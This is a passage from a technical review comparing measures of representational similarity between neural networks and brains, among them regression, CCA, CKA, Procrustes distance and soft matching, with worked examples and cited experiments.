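where α sets the strength of the penalty. After the map, the weights that restore the old predictions have length ‖A⁻¹β‖. This equals the old length for every β only if A is a rotation, so with a fixed penalty, ridge regression ignores rotations but no other linear maps. Multiplying all units by the same number also changes the result, unless the researcher adjusts α to compensate.

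In the two-unit example, we might want to predict a neuron that behaves exactly like the original house unit. After we subtract its mean, its responses to the face, the house, "both" and "neither" are −1, 1, 1 and −1. With a penalty of α = 4, ridge regression on the original system gives the house unit a weight of 4/(4 + 4), or 0.5, so the predicted responses are half the size of the true ones. The rotated system gives the same predictions. In the tripled system the weight is 12/(36 + 4), or 0.3, but the unit's responses are three times as large, so the predictions are 0.9 times the true size. Ridge regression therefore favours models that express the relevant signal strongly. Ordinary regression predicts the neuron perfectly from all three systems because it requires only that the signal be present.

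Neither method treats the two systems alike. The original system perfectly predicts a third system that has only a face unit, but the third system explains only half of the variance in the original because it has no information about houses. A model can therefore contain any number of features that the brain lacks and still predict the brain well. The choice of axes in the brain data can also matter. Rotating the data does not change the total variance that a regression explains, but it can change the average correlation across neurons when the predictions are imperfect.

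### Symmetric measures

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) treats both systems alike. It looks for a weighted sum of units in each system such that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible across stimuli. It then looks for another pair of sums, uncorrelated with the first, and continues until the smaller system has no more directions to offer. In symbols,

ρᵢ = max corr(Xwᵢ, Yvᵢ)

where wᵢ and vᵢ are the weights for the i-th pair. A common score is the mean of ρᵢ² over the p units of the smaller system. Any invertible linear map of either system leaves this score unchanged, because the search can undo it.

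CCA gives all directions equal importance, however little variance they account for, so noise in minor directions can affect the score. Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) is meant to avoid this. It first reduces each system to its largest principal components, the uncorrelated directions along which its responses vary most, keeping enough of them to explain a set share of the variance, often 99 per cent. It then applies CCA. SVCCA is unaffected by a linear map only if the map does not change which directions are kept. In the two-unit example, face and house each account for half of the original variance, but house accounts for 90 per cent after it is tripled. With a threshold of 85 per cent, SVCCA keeps both directions of the original and only the house direction of the tripled version. The face-only system then scores 1 against the original and 0 against the tripled version.

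Linear CKA does not search for weights at all. When the columns of both matrices have a mean of zero,

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The numerator adds up the squared inner products between every unit in one system and every unit in the other. Kornblith and colleagues show that the result is the same as comparing the two systems' tables of inner products between stimuli, which is why CKA ignores rotation. Comparing the original with the tripled version gives (4² + 12²) / (√(4² + 4²) × √(4² + 36²)), or 0.78, the same as the whitened cosine in the last section.

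Kornblith and colleagues also give a formula that connects CKA to CCA and regression. All three take every pair of principal components, one from each system, and square the correlation between them. CCA gives all the pairs equal weight. Regression weights each pair by the variance of the predicted component. CKA weights each pair by the variances of both components, so two systems get a high score when their largest components agree.

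For centred columns and the same number of units in each system, the Procrustes distance from the last section is

P(X, Y) = min ‖X − YQ‖

over all rotations Q. Its square is ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² minus twice the sum of the singular values of XᵀY, which also works for systems of different sizes. For the original and the tripled version, this gives 8 + 40 − 2 × 16 = 16, so the distance is 4. A related measure, the Riemannian shape distance, also ignores the overall size of the responses. It is an angle whose cosine here is 16/√(8 × 40), or 0.89.

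| Measure | Transformations it ignores | Rotated by 45° | Second unit tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression (variance explained) | Invertible linear maps of the predicting system; rotations of the predicted one | 1 | 1 |
| CCA (mean squared correlation) | Invertible linear maps of either system | 1 | 1 |
| SVCCA (99 per cent threshold) | Linear maps that do not change which directions it keeps | 1 | 1 |
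| Linear CKA | Rotation, uniform scaling | 1 | 0.78 |
| Riemannian shape (cosine) | Rotation, uniform scaling | 1 | 0.89 |
| Procrustes distance (0 is a perfect match) | Rotation | 0 | 4 |

CKA and Procrustes distance ignore the same differences between systems as RSA does, although researchers often discuss them alongside CCA. Harvey and colleagues proved in 2023 that the Procrustes distance, which is computed by fitting one system to the other, always equals a distance between the two tables of inner products, which requires no fitting. The Procrustes distance is zero exactly when the systems have the same RDM. To compare linear content regardless of its proportions, a researcher would have to use ordinary regression or CCA, and both have problems when there are more units than stimuli.

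### More units than stimuli

Suppose a researcher records 4,000 units while showing 100 images. If the 100 response patterns are linearly independent, weighted sums of the units can produce any list of 100 numbers, including the responses of a face unit or pure noise. The same is true of any other system with 4,000 units and independent patterns, so an invertible linear map can turn one system's responses into the other's. A measure that is unaffected by all such maps must therefore give both systems the same score against any third system, however different the two are. Kornblith and colleagues prove this for any representation with at least as many units as stimuli.

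The problem is common. A convolutional network, which applies the same filters at every position in an image, can have more units in one layer than there are images in its training set. Brain datasets usually include far fewer stimuli than such a training set.

Testing on new stimuli helps, because a perfect fit to 100 training images does not guarantee good predictions for others. But with more units than training stimuli, infinitely many sets of weights fit perfectly, and ordinary regression does not determine which to use. Ridge regression favors small weights, and as the penalty approaches zero, it converges on the smallest ones that fit. The size of the weights needed to read out a signal depends on how strongly the model expresses it, so the method is again insensitive only to rotation. In practice, linear predictivity is often closer to the geometry view than its definition suggests.

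Kornblith and colleagues also argue that the scale of different directions in a network's activity is meaningful. Gradient descent, the usual training method, learns fastest along the directions in which its inputs vary most, and networks trained from different random starting weights develop similar large principal components. A measure that ignores scale cannot show whether two networks share these components or only minor ones.

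One test of the measures used ten copies of a ten-layer convolutional network, each trained on small photographs from different random starting weights. For each layer in one copy, each measure was used to find the most similar layer in another copy, which should be the layer at the same depth.

| Measure | Correct layer found |
|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| SVCCA (two versions) | 9.9% and 15.1% |
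| CCA (two versions) | 1.4% and 10.6% |

CCA did no better than guessing, which would succeed about one time in ten. However, the researchers computed the regression score on the same images they used for fitting, so the test provides little evidence about linear predictivity on new stimuli. In a similar test on Transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, every measure performed reasonably well, though, and one version of CCA was among the best. CKA avoids the problem with linear maps, although its usual estimate is too high when there are few stimuli.

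### Why different networks get similar scores

A single score for linear predictivity combines two properties of a model, which Canatar, Feather and colleagues (2023), in *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment*, managed to separate. They divide the model's responses into principal components and write the prediction error of ridge regression as

E = Σᵢ Wᵢ Eᵢ(p), with Eᵢ(p) = κ² / [(1 − γ)(pλᵢ + κ)²]

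Here Wᵢ is the share of the variance in the brain data that lies along component i, λᵢ measures how much the model's responses vary along it, and p is the number of training stimuli. κ and γ are the same for every component. The error along a component shrinks as p grows, and shrinks faster when λᵢ is large. A model therefore predicts the brain well from limited data if its largest components are the ones that contain most of the variance in the brain data. This is why the tripled house unit in the earlier example was easier to use.

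Canatar and colleagues compared 516 layers from 32 vision networks with recordings from four visual areas. The formula predicted the regression errors almost perfectly in V4 and IT, and slightly less well in V1 and V2, for which they had only 135 stimuli. They then split each model's error into its overall size along the components and the number of components it was spread over. An error of 0.4 might come from a single component, or from four components with an error of 0.1 each. Models with nearly the same score often differed in how widely their error was spread.

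The formula also lets researchers separate the effects of training on λᵢ and Wᵢ. Canatar and colleagues combined the λᵢ from a trained network with the Wᵢ from an untrained one, and vice versa. In IT, the trained network's advantage came mainly from Wᵢ, meaning that training had moved the network's components closer to the directions in which IT responses vary. In V1, trained and untrained networks had similar errors. A network's rank can also depend on the number of training stimuli. If the information needed to predict brain responses lies in a network's small components, the network will do poorly with few stimuli but may outperform others with more.

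Another explanation for the similar scores, proposed by Chen and Bonner (2024) in *Universal Dimensions of Visual Representation*, is that very different networks share a small set of features with one another and with the brain. They extracted more than 200,000 principal components from vision networks that differed in their starting weights, architecture or training task. For each component, they used ridge regression to measure how well other networks could predict it and how well fMRI responses from eight people could. They used 872 images that all eight had seen.

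Most components were specific to one network and were hard to predict from other networks or from brain responses. A small minority were predictable from nearly all the networks, and brain responses predicted these best. Hardly any components were easy to predict from brain responses but not from other networks. The pattern held when the researchers replaced regression with a search for the single best-matching unit or voxel. Untrained networks also shared components, but brain responses predicted these much less well, so the agreement does not come only from passing similar images through similar filters.

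Chen and Bonner then cut each network down to its ten or five most widely shared components. The networks' RSA similarity to visual cortex barely fell, and for trained networks it rose slightly. RSA depends mostly on the directions with the largest variance, while regression can also use small components, so the result does not show that ten components would be enough for linear predictivity. They had also discarded information about where in an image each feature appeared, which matters in much of visual cortex.

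The networks may share components because these reflect something basic about natural images, or because the networks learned in similar ways. Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, moved the weights of trained image classifiers in directions that left their outputs almost unchanged. The altered networks' internal responses differed more from the original network's than did those of independently trained networks with other architectures and tasks. A network can therefore perform well without the usual representation, and the agreement that Chen and Bonner found may be partly due to gradient descent as well as to the images.

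### Using animals to choose the map

Researchers can partly test whether linear maps are the right ones by checking which maps work between real animals. Thobani and colleagues define the inter-animal transform class as the strictest set of maps that predicts one animal's responses from another's as accurately as possible. Maps from the same class should then predict an animal's responses from a model's, and the model's from the animal's.

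They judge a candidate set of maps by two criteria. It should predict responses in the same brain area of another animal, and it should not make different areas look alike. For the second criterion they use a silhouette score,

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the average dissimilarity between one animal's area and the same area in other animals, and b is its average dissimilarity to different areas. If a is 0.2 and b is 0.8, the score is 0.75. A set of maps that is too loose lowers b, because everything matches everything. One that is too strict raises a, because even the same area in two animals fails to match.

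They first tried this on artificial "animals", copies of a network that models mouse visual cortex, each trained from a different random start. Linear regression predicted one copy from another only moderately well in the middle layers. The cause was the activation function, which turns each unit's summed input into its output. The summed inputs in any two copies were close to linearly related at every layer. The activation function disturbed this relation, and the next layer's summed inputs restored it. They call this pattern "zippering".

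They therefore built a map that reverses the activation function, applies a linear map and applies the activation function again. It predicted the other copies almost as well as a seven-layer network trained on a million response patterns, and it distinguished better between layers. Soft matching, which pairs individual units, did worse than linear regression on both criteria.

With real animals, the best map depended on the type of recording. Thobani and colleagues used responses from 31 mice to 118 visual stimuli, and an approximate version of their map predicted the responses of a new mouse's neurons better than linear regression did. In human fMRI responses to 1,000 images, ridge regression performed best, perhaps because averaging over the neurons in a voxel hides the effect of the activation function. Regressions that pushed most weights to zero did worse on both criteria. The fMRI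 result supports linear maps for comparing voxels, but the mouse result suggests that firing rates in two animals are not quite linearly related, even if the inputs that drive them are.

Requiring a match in both directions also removes a weakness of ordinary linear predictivity. A model can predict brain responses even if it has many features that the brain lacks, but those features cannot be predicted from brain responses. Thobani and colleagues compared networks trained with and without a constraint that encourages nearby units to respond alike, as nearby neurons in visual cortex do. The networks predicted brain responses nearly equally well, but those with a moderate constraint were clearly easier to predict from brain responses. Earlier work had also found that these networks best reproduced the layout of visual cortex. A model's score in this direction may be unfairly low, though, if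 the experiment missed the neurons that carry some of the model's features.

The method has not yet identified the true class of maps for any species. The researchers compared only a few familiar classes, and varying a network's random starting weights may not reproduce the ways real brains differ. *Only Brains Align with Brains* extends the use of brains as the standard by comparing a model's pattern of similarity across brain regions with the pattern that one brain shows with another.

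Yamins and Nayebi argue that for hard enough tasks the choice between linear maps and unit matching hardly matters, because linear agreement implies that individual units also agree. Thobani and colleagues propose an interim compromise, a map that would correct for the activation function but let units mix only within limited groups. It would be stricter than a full linear map and looser than pairing units. They have not yet estimated such a map from data.

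## The case for matching individual units

Measures of geometry and linear content can treat two systems as equivalent even when one carries a face signal on a single unit and the other spreads it over thousands. Meenakshi Khosla, Alex Williams, Nancy Kanwisher and their colleagues object that the tuning of single units is part of a representation, so a measure that ignores rotation discards evidence.

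Khosla and Williams set out two hypotheses. If native axes are arbitrary, two networks trained from different random starting weights may arrive at the same geometry, but there is no reason to expect a unit in one network to resemble any unit in the other. If the axes are not arbitrary, units with similar tuning should appear in both. RSA and CKA give the same score in either case, so they cannot distinguish the two hypotheses. Rotation tests, which check whether units still match after one system's axes are rotated, support the second hypothesis in many networks, though not in all.

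### Why the axes might matter

Artificial networks apply nonlinear functions such as ReLU to each unit separately. Khosla and Williams argue that because these functions act along the native axes, they may favour some axes over others. In the two-unit example, the next layer could not undo a rotation applied before the ReLU.

Constraints on single units can also affect tuning in ways that researchers can check against the brain. *Accuracy optimized neural networks do not effectively model optic flow tuning* compares several networks with neurons in MSTd, a brain area that responds to the motion an animal sees as it moves. These neurons typically have one preferred direction of rotation. Networks with a non-negativity constraint tended to develop units with one preferred direction too, while units in ordinary networks often had several.

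Axes also matter because they affect how much wiring a brain needs. The readout argument for geometry relies on a rotation leaving the overall length of a receiving neuron's weights unchanged, but weights of the same length can require very different amounts of wiring. Suppose one neuron out of 10,000 carries a signal, and a rotation spreads that signal evenly over all of them. A receiving neuron that needed one connection of strength 1 now needs 10,000 connections of strength 0.01. The length is still 1, but the total strength is 100. The need to limit wiring explains why a brain might use axes that concentrate signals in few neurons, but it does not show that two brains would use the same axes.

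Some selective neurons, such as those that respond to faces, places or food, recur across individuals, which suggests that individual units may be worth matching. One could explain this selectivity by the importance of these categories to people. *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* objects that artificial networks also contain units selective for particular classes, even though the classes have no such importance to them. It hypothesizes instead that certain axes help a network perform its task once nonlinear functions have made some directions different from others.

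Recurring units are easiest to see in the first layer of an image classifier. Khosla and Williams display the 64 filters in the first layer of AlexNet, many of which detect edges at particular orientations. After a random rotation of the filters, hardly any edge detectors remain, yet CKA, CCA and Procrustes distance treat the two sets as equivalent. But such familiar examples are weak evidence about other units. Most units in deeper layers don't respond to anything people can name, and many neurons in higher brain areas respond to mixtures of features. To find out whether their tuning recurs too, researchers need a way to compare units without labelling them.

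### Pairing units by correlation

In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four copies of a network based on AlexNet, each from different random starting weights. Each copy classified about 59 per cent of the validation images correctly. In the convolutional layers, they treated each filter as one unit and pooled its responses over all image positions. They then correlated every unit in one copy with every unit in the same layer of another.

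They used these correlations to pair units in two ways. One-to-one matching pairs each unit with a different partner so that the sum of the correlations is as large as possible. Semi-matching pairs each unit in the first copy with the unit in the second that it correlates with most, even if several units share that partner.

The two methods agreed on most units, especially those with close counterparts. In the first layer, the correlations ranged from nearly 1 for the best semi-matched pairs to about 0.3 for the worst. Deeper layers matched less well:

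| Convolutional layer | Units with no partner correlated above 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 37% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 4 | 92% |
| 5 | 75% |

Correlation detects only linear relations, so Li and colleagues repeated the pairing with mutual information, which detects any statistical dependence. Seven of the eight best pairs in the first layer stayed the same.

Where the two methods disagreed, one-to-one matching often produced much worse pairs. Li and colleagues suggest that networks may use different numbers of units for the same features. If one network has six units for faces and the other has five, one-to-one matching must pair the sixth with an almost unrelated unit.

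They therefore tried a mapping between the two extremes, which predicts each unit from a weighted sum of units in the other copy, with a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero. In the first layer, this mapping used an average of 4.7 units to predict each unit, and the error rose from 0.170 without the penalty to 0.235 with it. In the second layer, it used an average of 2.5 units, and the error rose only from 0.372 to 0.392. Predictions for the deeper layers were poor even without the penalty, so the results there were inconclusive.

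Predicting one unit would have taken a large share of the other copy's units if the two copies had differed by an arbitrary rotation, and only one unit if their axes had been identical. Li and colleagues conclude that some units recur individually, while others form small groups that cover the same features along different axes. This supports the importance of axes in early layers, but it also suggests that one-to-one matching is too strict.

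### One-to-one matching as a distance

Williams and colleagues obtain a distance from one-to-one matching by changing one part of the Procrustes distance. Instead of searching all rotations for the best fit, they search only the reorderings of units:

min ‖X − YP‖, where P only shuffles the columns of Y

Klabunde and colleagues list this measure under two names, permutation Procrustes and one-to-one matching distance. Williams and colleagues call one-to-one matching the most stringent notion of representational similarity. Every reordering is a rotation, so the permutation distance is never smaller than the ordinary Procrustes distance. *Representational dissimilarity metric spaces for stochastic neural networks* (2022) explains that both are true metrics. Each distance is the same in both directions, and the distance between two networks is never greater than the sum of their distances to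 a third.

Even 20 units can be ordered in more than two quintillion ways, but standard algorithms for assignment problems find the best order without trying them all. The more serious limitation is that both systems must have the same number of units, which rules out most comparisons between a brain and a network.

### Soft matching as a transport problem

Khosla and Williams remove this limitation by letting each unit divide its match among several others. Each of the Nₓ units in the first system starts with an equal share, 1/Nₓ, of a total of 1. Each of the Nᵧ units in the second must receive 1/Nᵧ. Moving a share from unit i to unit j costs more when their tunings differ more, and the soft matching distance is the square root of the lowest possible total cost:

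d(X, Y) = √( min Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ ‖xᵢ − yⱼ‖² )

Here xᵢ and yⱼ are columns of the two response matrices, and Pᵢⱼ is the amount moved from unit i to unit j. The entries of P cannot be negative, each row must sum to 1/Nₓ, and each column must sum to 1/Nᵧ. This is an optimal transport problem.

Researchers who prefer a similarity score can instead maximise Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ corr(xᵢ, yⱼ), the average correlation between matched units. If each column has a mean of zero and a length of 1, the same P solves both problems.

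The two-unit example shows why this procedure returns a one-to-one pairing when the systems have the same number of units. To compare the original with its rotated version, let p be the amount that the face unit sends to the first rotated unit. The constraints then fix the other amounts:

| | First rotated unit | Second rotated unit |
|---|---|---|
| Face unit | p (correlation 0.71) | ½ − p (correlation 0.71) |
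| House unit | ½ − p (correlation −0.71) | p (correlation 0.71) |

Multiplying each amount by its correlation and adding the results gives 1.41p. Since p lies between 0 and ½, this sum is largest when p is ½. Each unit then has exactly one partner, and the average matched correlation is 0.71.

The same reasoning works for any number of units. The quantity to optimise is a weighted sum of the entries of P, so at least one best solution lies at a corner of the set of allowed matrices. When Nₓ = Nᵧ = N, the corners are exactly the permutation matrices divided by N, by the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem. The soft matching distance is then the one-to-one distance divided by √N.

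Computing time grows roughly as n³ log n for two systems with n units each, so doubling the number of units makes the calculation take a little more than eight times as long. This is practical for many layers but slow for very wide ones.

### What happens to scale

The average matched correlation falls from 1 to 0.71 when the original system rotates, and it stays at 1 when the house unit triples. RSA does the opposite, since it ignores the rotation and detects the tripling. The distance versions of unit matching respond to both:

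| Measure | Rotated by 45° | Second unit tripled |
|---|---|---|
| Average matched correlation (1 is a perfect match) | 0.71 | 1 |
| One-to-one matching distance (0 is a perfect match) | 2.16 | 4 |
| The same distance, with both systems scaled to the same overall size | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| Ordinary Procrustes distance | 0 | 4 |

All the distances use centred columns. The unscaled distance is larger for stronger responses in the house unit than for the loss of both tunings, which is a fair criticism of a method meant to detect differences in tuning. Scaling the two systems to the same overall size, as Khosla and Williams do, reverses the order here, but only the correlation removes the effect of tripling a single unit.

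For ReLU networks, there is good reason to remove the scale of each unit's responses, because the next layer can undo any positive rescaling. Kutomanov (2026), in *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks*, goes further and matches units by which inputs activate them, ignoring how strongly they respond. But a unit that barely responds then counts as much as one that dominates the layer, and in a noisy recording the weaker unit may be mostly noise.

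### Large systems and duplicated units

Matching can also favour large systems. Suppose one system has only a face unit, another has only a house unit, and the original has both. Semi-matching from either small system to the original gives a perfect score of 1, although the correlation between the two small systems is 0. Khosla and Williams use a similar example to argue that semi-matching rates a wide layer as similar to almost everything. Assigning each unit of the smaller system a separate partner and ignoring the rest has the same flaw. Soft matching gives 0.5 in both comparisons, because half of the small system's share must go to a unit it does not resemble.

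Chance makes the problem worse. With 100 stimuli and 4,000 candidate units of pure noise, the best candidate typically correlates at about 0.35 with any given unit. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) therefore chooses the partners on one set of stimuli and calculates the correlations on another. This removes the chance matches, but a large system can still score well because it contains a wider range of real features. The paper describes letting units in the larger system stay unmatched as useful. That is reasonable for testing whether a model contains the brain's features, but not for testing whether the two systems are alike.

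Soft matching gives a perfect score when a system is compared with a version in which every unit appears twice, because each original unit divides its share between its two copies. The score can fall when only some units are duplicated. Suppose the original has one face unit and one house unit, and the other system has two identical face units and one house unit. The house unit has half of the total share in the original but only a third in the other system. The remaining sixth has to move from the house unit to a face unit, and the two have a correlation of 0, so the score is 5/6, or 0.83.

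Whether this counts as an error depends on whether the number of units devoted to a feature is part of the representation. There is some reason to think it is, since regions rich in face-selective neurons appear reliably in different people. Duplication also changes the geometry, because a second face unit increases the distance between any image with a face and any image without one. Ordinary linear regression and semi-matching ignore the extra copy, so a researcher who considers duplication irrelevant has a reason to prefer them.

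### Letting units go unmatched

Real recordings contain dead channels, noisy neurons and voxels from just outside the intended area. Ordinary soft matching has to give each of them a partner. *Partial Soft-Matching Distance for Neural Representational Comparison with Partial Unit Correspondence* (Kapoor, Williams and Khosla, 2026) relaxes this requirement. The rows of P may sum to less than 1/Nₓ and the columns to less than 1/Nᵧ, as long as all the entries sum to a chosen share s. If s is 0.8, a fifth of each system's total share can remain unmatched.

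To choose s, they solve the problem for many values and look for the point where the cost curve bends most sharply, which suggests that matching more units would mean accepting bad pairs. In one simulation, two populations shared 100 matching units, and the researchers added 20 noise units to the first and 90 to the second. The method left 47 per cent of the total unmatched, which is the proportion of noise in the larger population (90/190).

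Another simulation tested whether the method could choose between two models of a population of 100 units. Model A had counterparts of all 100, plus 60 units of noise. Model B had 100 units, 80 of which had counterparts in the population. Ordinary soft matching gave model B the higher correlation (0.415 to 0.339), while partial matching gave model A the higher one (0.715 to 0.645). Model A is the better choice only if the 60 extra units are an accident of measurement. A researcher might prefer model B if they were real features that the brain lacked, and the correlations alone are not enough to tell which case applies.

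Leaving units out can also bring back the bias towards large systems. If half of the total may go unmatched, the system with only a face unit has a matched correlation of 1 with the original. Any report of a partial score therefore needs to include the share that was matched.

Kapoor and colleagues then compared voxels from two people in the Natural Scenes Dataset, a large collection of fMRI responses to photographs. They used the dorsal (upper) and ventral (lower) parts of visual areas V1, V2 and V3. As they lowered s, the remaining voxels were increasingly reliable across repeated presentations, although the method did not use any information about reliability. They found the same result in a second pair of people.

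They also pooled the voxels from two regions, matched them between people, and counted how many matches joined voxels from the same region. Partial matching was more precise than ordinary soft matching for all 15 pairs of regions. The improvement was often tiny, such as from 0.880 to 0.884 for one pair. The largest, from 0.833 to 0.971, came from using only 42 per cent of the voxels. A much simpler rule, which excludes voxels with a noise ceiling below 0.3, was more precise than partial matching for eight pairs, less precise for six and equal for one. That rule requires repeated measurements, so partial matching is most useful where researchers have none.

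In two copies of ResNet-18, an image classifier, the researchers generated the image that most excited each of a sample of units. The images were nearly identical across the copies for the best-matched tenth of units, but quite different for the worst-matched tenth. Partial matching also identified poorly matched units almost as well as removing units one at a time and recalculating the score, which takes time that grows as n⁴ log n. However, the cost curve sometimes has no clear bend, which makes the choice of s arbitrary, and the distance that partial matching produces is not a true metric.

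Sparse sampling is a harder problem than noise. If two animals had identical copies of a brain area containing a million neurons, no two tuned alike, a researcher who recorded 1,000 neurons at random from each would, on average, capture only one neuron together with its exact counterpart. Soft matching does not need exact counterparts, because it compares two distributions of tuning, and two random samples will resemble each other if many neurons in the area have similar tuning. The more varied the tuning, the less the samples will resemble each other. Partial matching cannot distinguish a counterpart that the electrodes missed from one that does not exist. A fairer test is whether a model matches an animal's neurons as well as an equally small sample from another animal does.

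### Matching layers as well as units

Soft matching compares one layer with one other layer. To compare whole networks, researchers usually find the best match for each layer separately, which can leave some layers unused and match others many times. Shah and Khosla (2025), in *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport*, match layers and units together. They first solve the soft matching problem for every possible pair of layers. They then use the mismatch that remains in each pair to set up a second transport problem, which distributes each layer's share across the layers of the other network. If the networks have equal depth, this pairs their layers one-to-one. Otherwise, a layer in the shallower network can match several in the deeper one.

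Shah and Khosla score the result by predicting each unit's responses to new stimuli from the units matched to it and averaging the correlations. They tested the method on language models, people and image models.

In six comparisons between language models from the Llama and Qwen families, using 2,552 prompts, multi-level matching scored between 0.38 and 0.56, higher than layer-by-layer matching in every case. Both early and late layers matched mostly with layers at similar relative depths. However, a control that randomly shuffled the layer assignments scored within 0.05 of the full method each time, and it scored higher than layer-by-layer matching in four of the six comparisons. Much of the advantage may therefore come from combining predictions from several layers, whether or not they are the right layers.

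For the brain, they treated seven visual regions as layers and compared four people's fMRI responses to 1,000 photographs. The method scored between 0.20 and 0.24, no better than layer-by-layer matching, but unlike layer-by-layer matching, it consistently paired each region with the same region in the other person. All four people had the same seven regions, so the requirement to use each region exactly once ruled out many possible mistakes.

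In ten comparisons between vision transformers, multi-level matching beat the layer-by-layer method only five times. When Shah and Khosla allowed the units to rotate before matching, the scores rose to between 0.58 and 0.85 and were higher than those of every alternative in all ten comparisons. They attribute this to the residual stream, the running total to which each layer of a transformer adds its output, because earlier work had found no privileged axes there. Without privileged axes, pairing single units misses similarity that rotation-blind measures can detect.

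The method takes a lot of computation because comparing two networks with L layers each means solving L² matching problems, so Shah and Khosla limited the rotating version to vision transformers. As a demonstration, they added a third level to match 154 stages of training between two copies of a small language model, and found that early stages matched early stages and late stages matched late ones.

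### Voxels are not neurons

The fMRI experiments apply a theory about neurons to voxels. A ReLU acts on a single unit and a connection starts from a single neuron, but nothing in the brain applies a function to a voxel or reads one out. The theoretical reasons for caring about native axes therefore do not extend directly to voxels.

Matching voxels can still show that two people have patches of cortex with similar average tuning, but the similarity may be very coarse. The ventral parts of V1, V2 and V3 respond to the upper half of the visual field and the dorsal parts to the lower half. In the experiment by Kapoor and colleagues, ordinary soft matching had a precision of at least 0.81 when the two regions covered different halves, and at most 0.80 when they covered the same half. The part of the visual field a voxel responds to seems to account for much of its match, perhaps more than which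 features its neurons prefer.

Thobani and colleagues' direct comparison of maps also favoured ridge regression for human fMRI data. A defender of unit matching can correctly answer that averaging neurons within a voxel blurs their tuning, so a weak match between voxels is poor evidence that the underlying neurons differ. This blurring also means that a strong match reveals little about the neurons. Sparse Component Alignment avoids pairing voxels by comparing components extracted from many of them. Artificial units can raise a similar difficulty when each responds to several unrelated things, and one option is to match features learned by sparse autoencoders instead.

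## The case that similar representations need not mean similar computation

Researchers who compare geometry, linear content or individual units disagree about which score to compute from two response matrices, but most expect the right score to show whether two systems work alike. Their critics doubt that any score could show this, because a response matrix doesn't record which feature of a stimulus caused each response or what the rest of the system did with that response.

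Suppose that in the two-unit example, the face images happen to be the bright ones and the house images the ones with many straight lines. One system has a face unit and a house unit, and another has a brightness unit and a straight-line unit. Their response matrices are identical, so RSA, regression and one-to-one matching all give a perfect score. The difference would appear only with a new image, such as a face in the dark.

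A similarity score can be wrongly high for systems that compute different things, which is the error discussed here, or wrongly low for systems that compute the same thing. The two errors have different causes, and better stimuli help much more with the first than with the second.

### Features that vary together

*Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) calls a match like the one between faces and brightness a "mimic effect". Its simplest demonstration uses stimuli with two numerical features, so each stimulus is a point on a plane. The similarity of two stimuli depends on the distance between their points in one system and on the angle between those points, seen from the origin, in the other.

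The 100 stimuli formed two clusters. When the clusters were centred on (1, 8) and (8, 1), their centres were 9.9 apart and 76 degrees apart as seen from the origin. Both systems told the clusters apart, and the systems' geometries correlated strongly. When the clusters were centred on (1, 1) and (8, 8), their centres were still 9.9 apart but lay in the same direction from the origin. Neither system had changed, but only the one based on distance separated the clusters clearly, and the correlation was low.

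In the next experiment, Dujmović and colleagues used small photographs in ten categories to train copies of VGG-16, an image classifier. They trained one copy normally and others on photographs with one added pixel, whose position indicated the category. They chose the ten positions so that the distances between them correlated above 0.9 with the distances between categories in the normal network. The copies trained with the pixel classified images perfectly when it was present and did no better than guessing when it was absent. With the pixel present, their RSA scores with the normal network were about as high as the scores between two normal networks. When the researchers chose positions whose distances did not follow the normal network's geometry, the scores were much lower, even though those copies relied on the pixel just as much.

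Dujmović and colleagues then repeated the experiment with brain data. For macaque IT responses to 3,200 images, they used a white patch of 5 by 5 pixels as the marker and chose its positions to follow the monkeys' RDM. For human IT, they used the 92 images from the 2008 comparison of humans and monkeys and placed the pixels by hand. They put the pixels for animate categories near one another, and did the same for the two kinds of face. In both cases, the networks that relied on the marker matched IT as well as networks trained on natural images. The human result is more worrying because the researchers did not need the brain data to choose the positions. Colour, texture or any other feature that follows the same broad hierarchy of categories might produce a similar score.

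A weakness of these brain comparisons is that the networks saw the markers, but the monkeys and people had seen the original images. When the networks also received the original images, their scores were low, so the usual practice of showing both systems the same stimuli would have exposed the confound. A natural confound would be harder to catch because it would be in the images both systems saw. Cross-validation would not help, since the held-out images would contain it too, and researchers can only correct for confounds they know about. Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that a confound explains any published result.

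One could reply that the geometry is the representation. Some philosophers hold that a representation gets its content from its relations to other representations in the same system. On this view, two systems with the same geometry represent the world in the same way, even if they respond to different features. Dujmović and colleagues answer that this leaves out what neuroscientists often want to know, such as whether a visual system recognises objects by their shape or by how their surfaces reflect light. The reply also does not explain why two systems should count as alike for one set of images and different for another.

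### Strong signals hide weak ones

A score can also mislead when the stimuli contain no confound. *Representation biases* reviews experiments on small networks trained on tasks the researchers designed. A typical network had 32 binary inputs and two outputs. The easy output gave the value of one input. The hard output indicated whether an odd number of four other inputs were on, which no weighted sum of the inputs can determine. The network learned to compute both perfectly, including on new inputs, but in its last hidden layer the easy feature explained more than 50 per cent of the variance and the hard feature only about 5 per cent.

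The researchers used RSA to compare networks trained on both an easy and a hard task with networks trained on only one of them. The two-task networks looked very similar to the easy-only networks and very different from the hard-only networks, although they shared a task with each group. The hard-only networks did not even look much like one another.

This is partly because networks tend to learn easy features first, and the features they learn first take up more of the variance. When the researchers trained a network on the hard task first, the gap narrowed. Networks can also compute a hard feature in several ways, and no linear map can convert the resulting response patterns into one another. Two networks can therefore solve the same hard task and share little of the activity involved.

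This is a problem for noise ceilings based on differences between individuals, the kind that *Explanatory models in neuroscience* recommends. In another comparison, networks trained on several hard tasks resembled networks trained only on easy tasks more than they resembled one another. If the hard-task networks were animals, their similarity to one another would set the noise ceiling, and a model that couldn't perform any of their tasks would exceed it.

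Matching individual units may not solve the problem. In the two-task network, most units responded to the easy feature, and even units that carried information about the hard feature tended to vary more with the easy one. *Representation biases* argues that soft matching therefore has the same weakness, because it relies on correlations between units.

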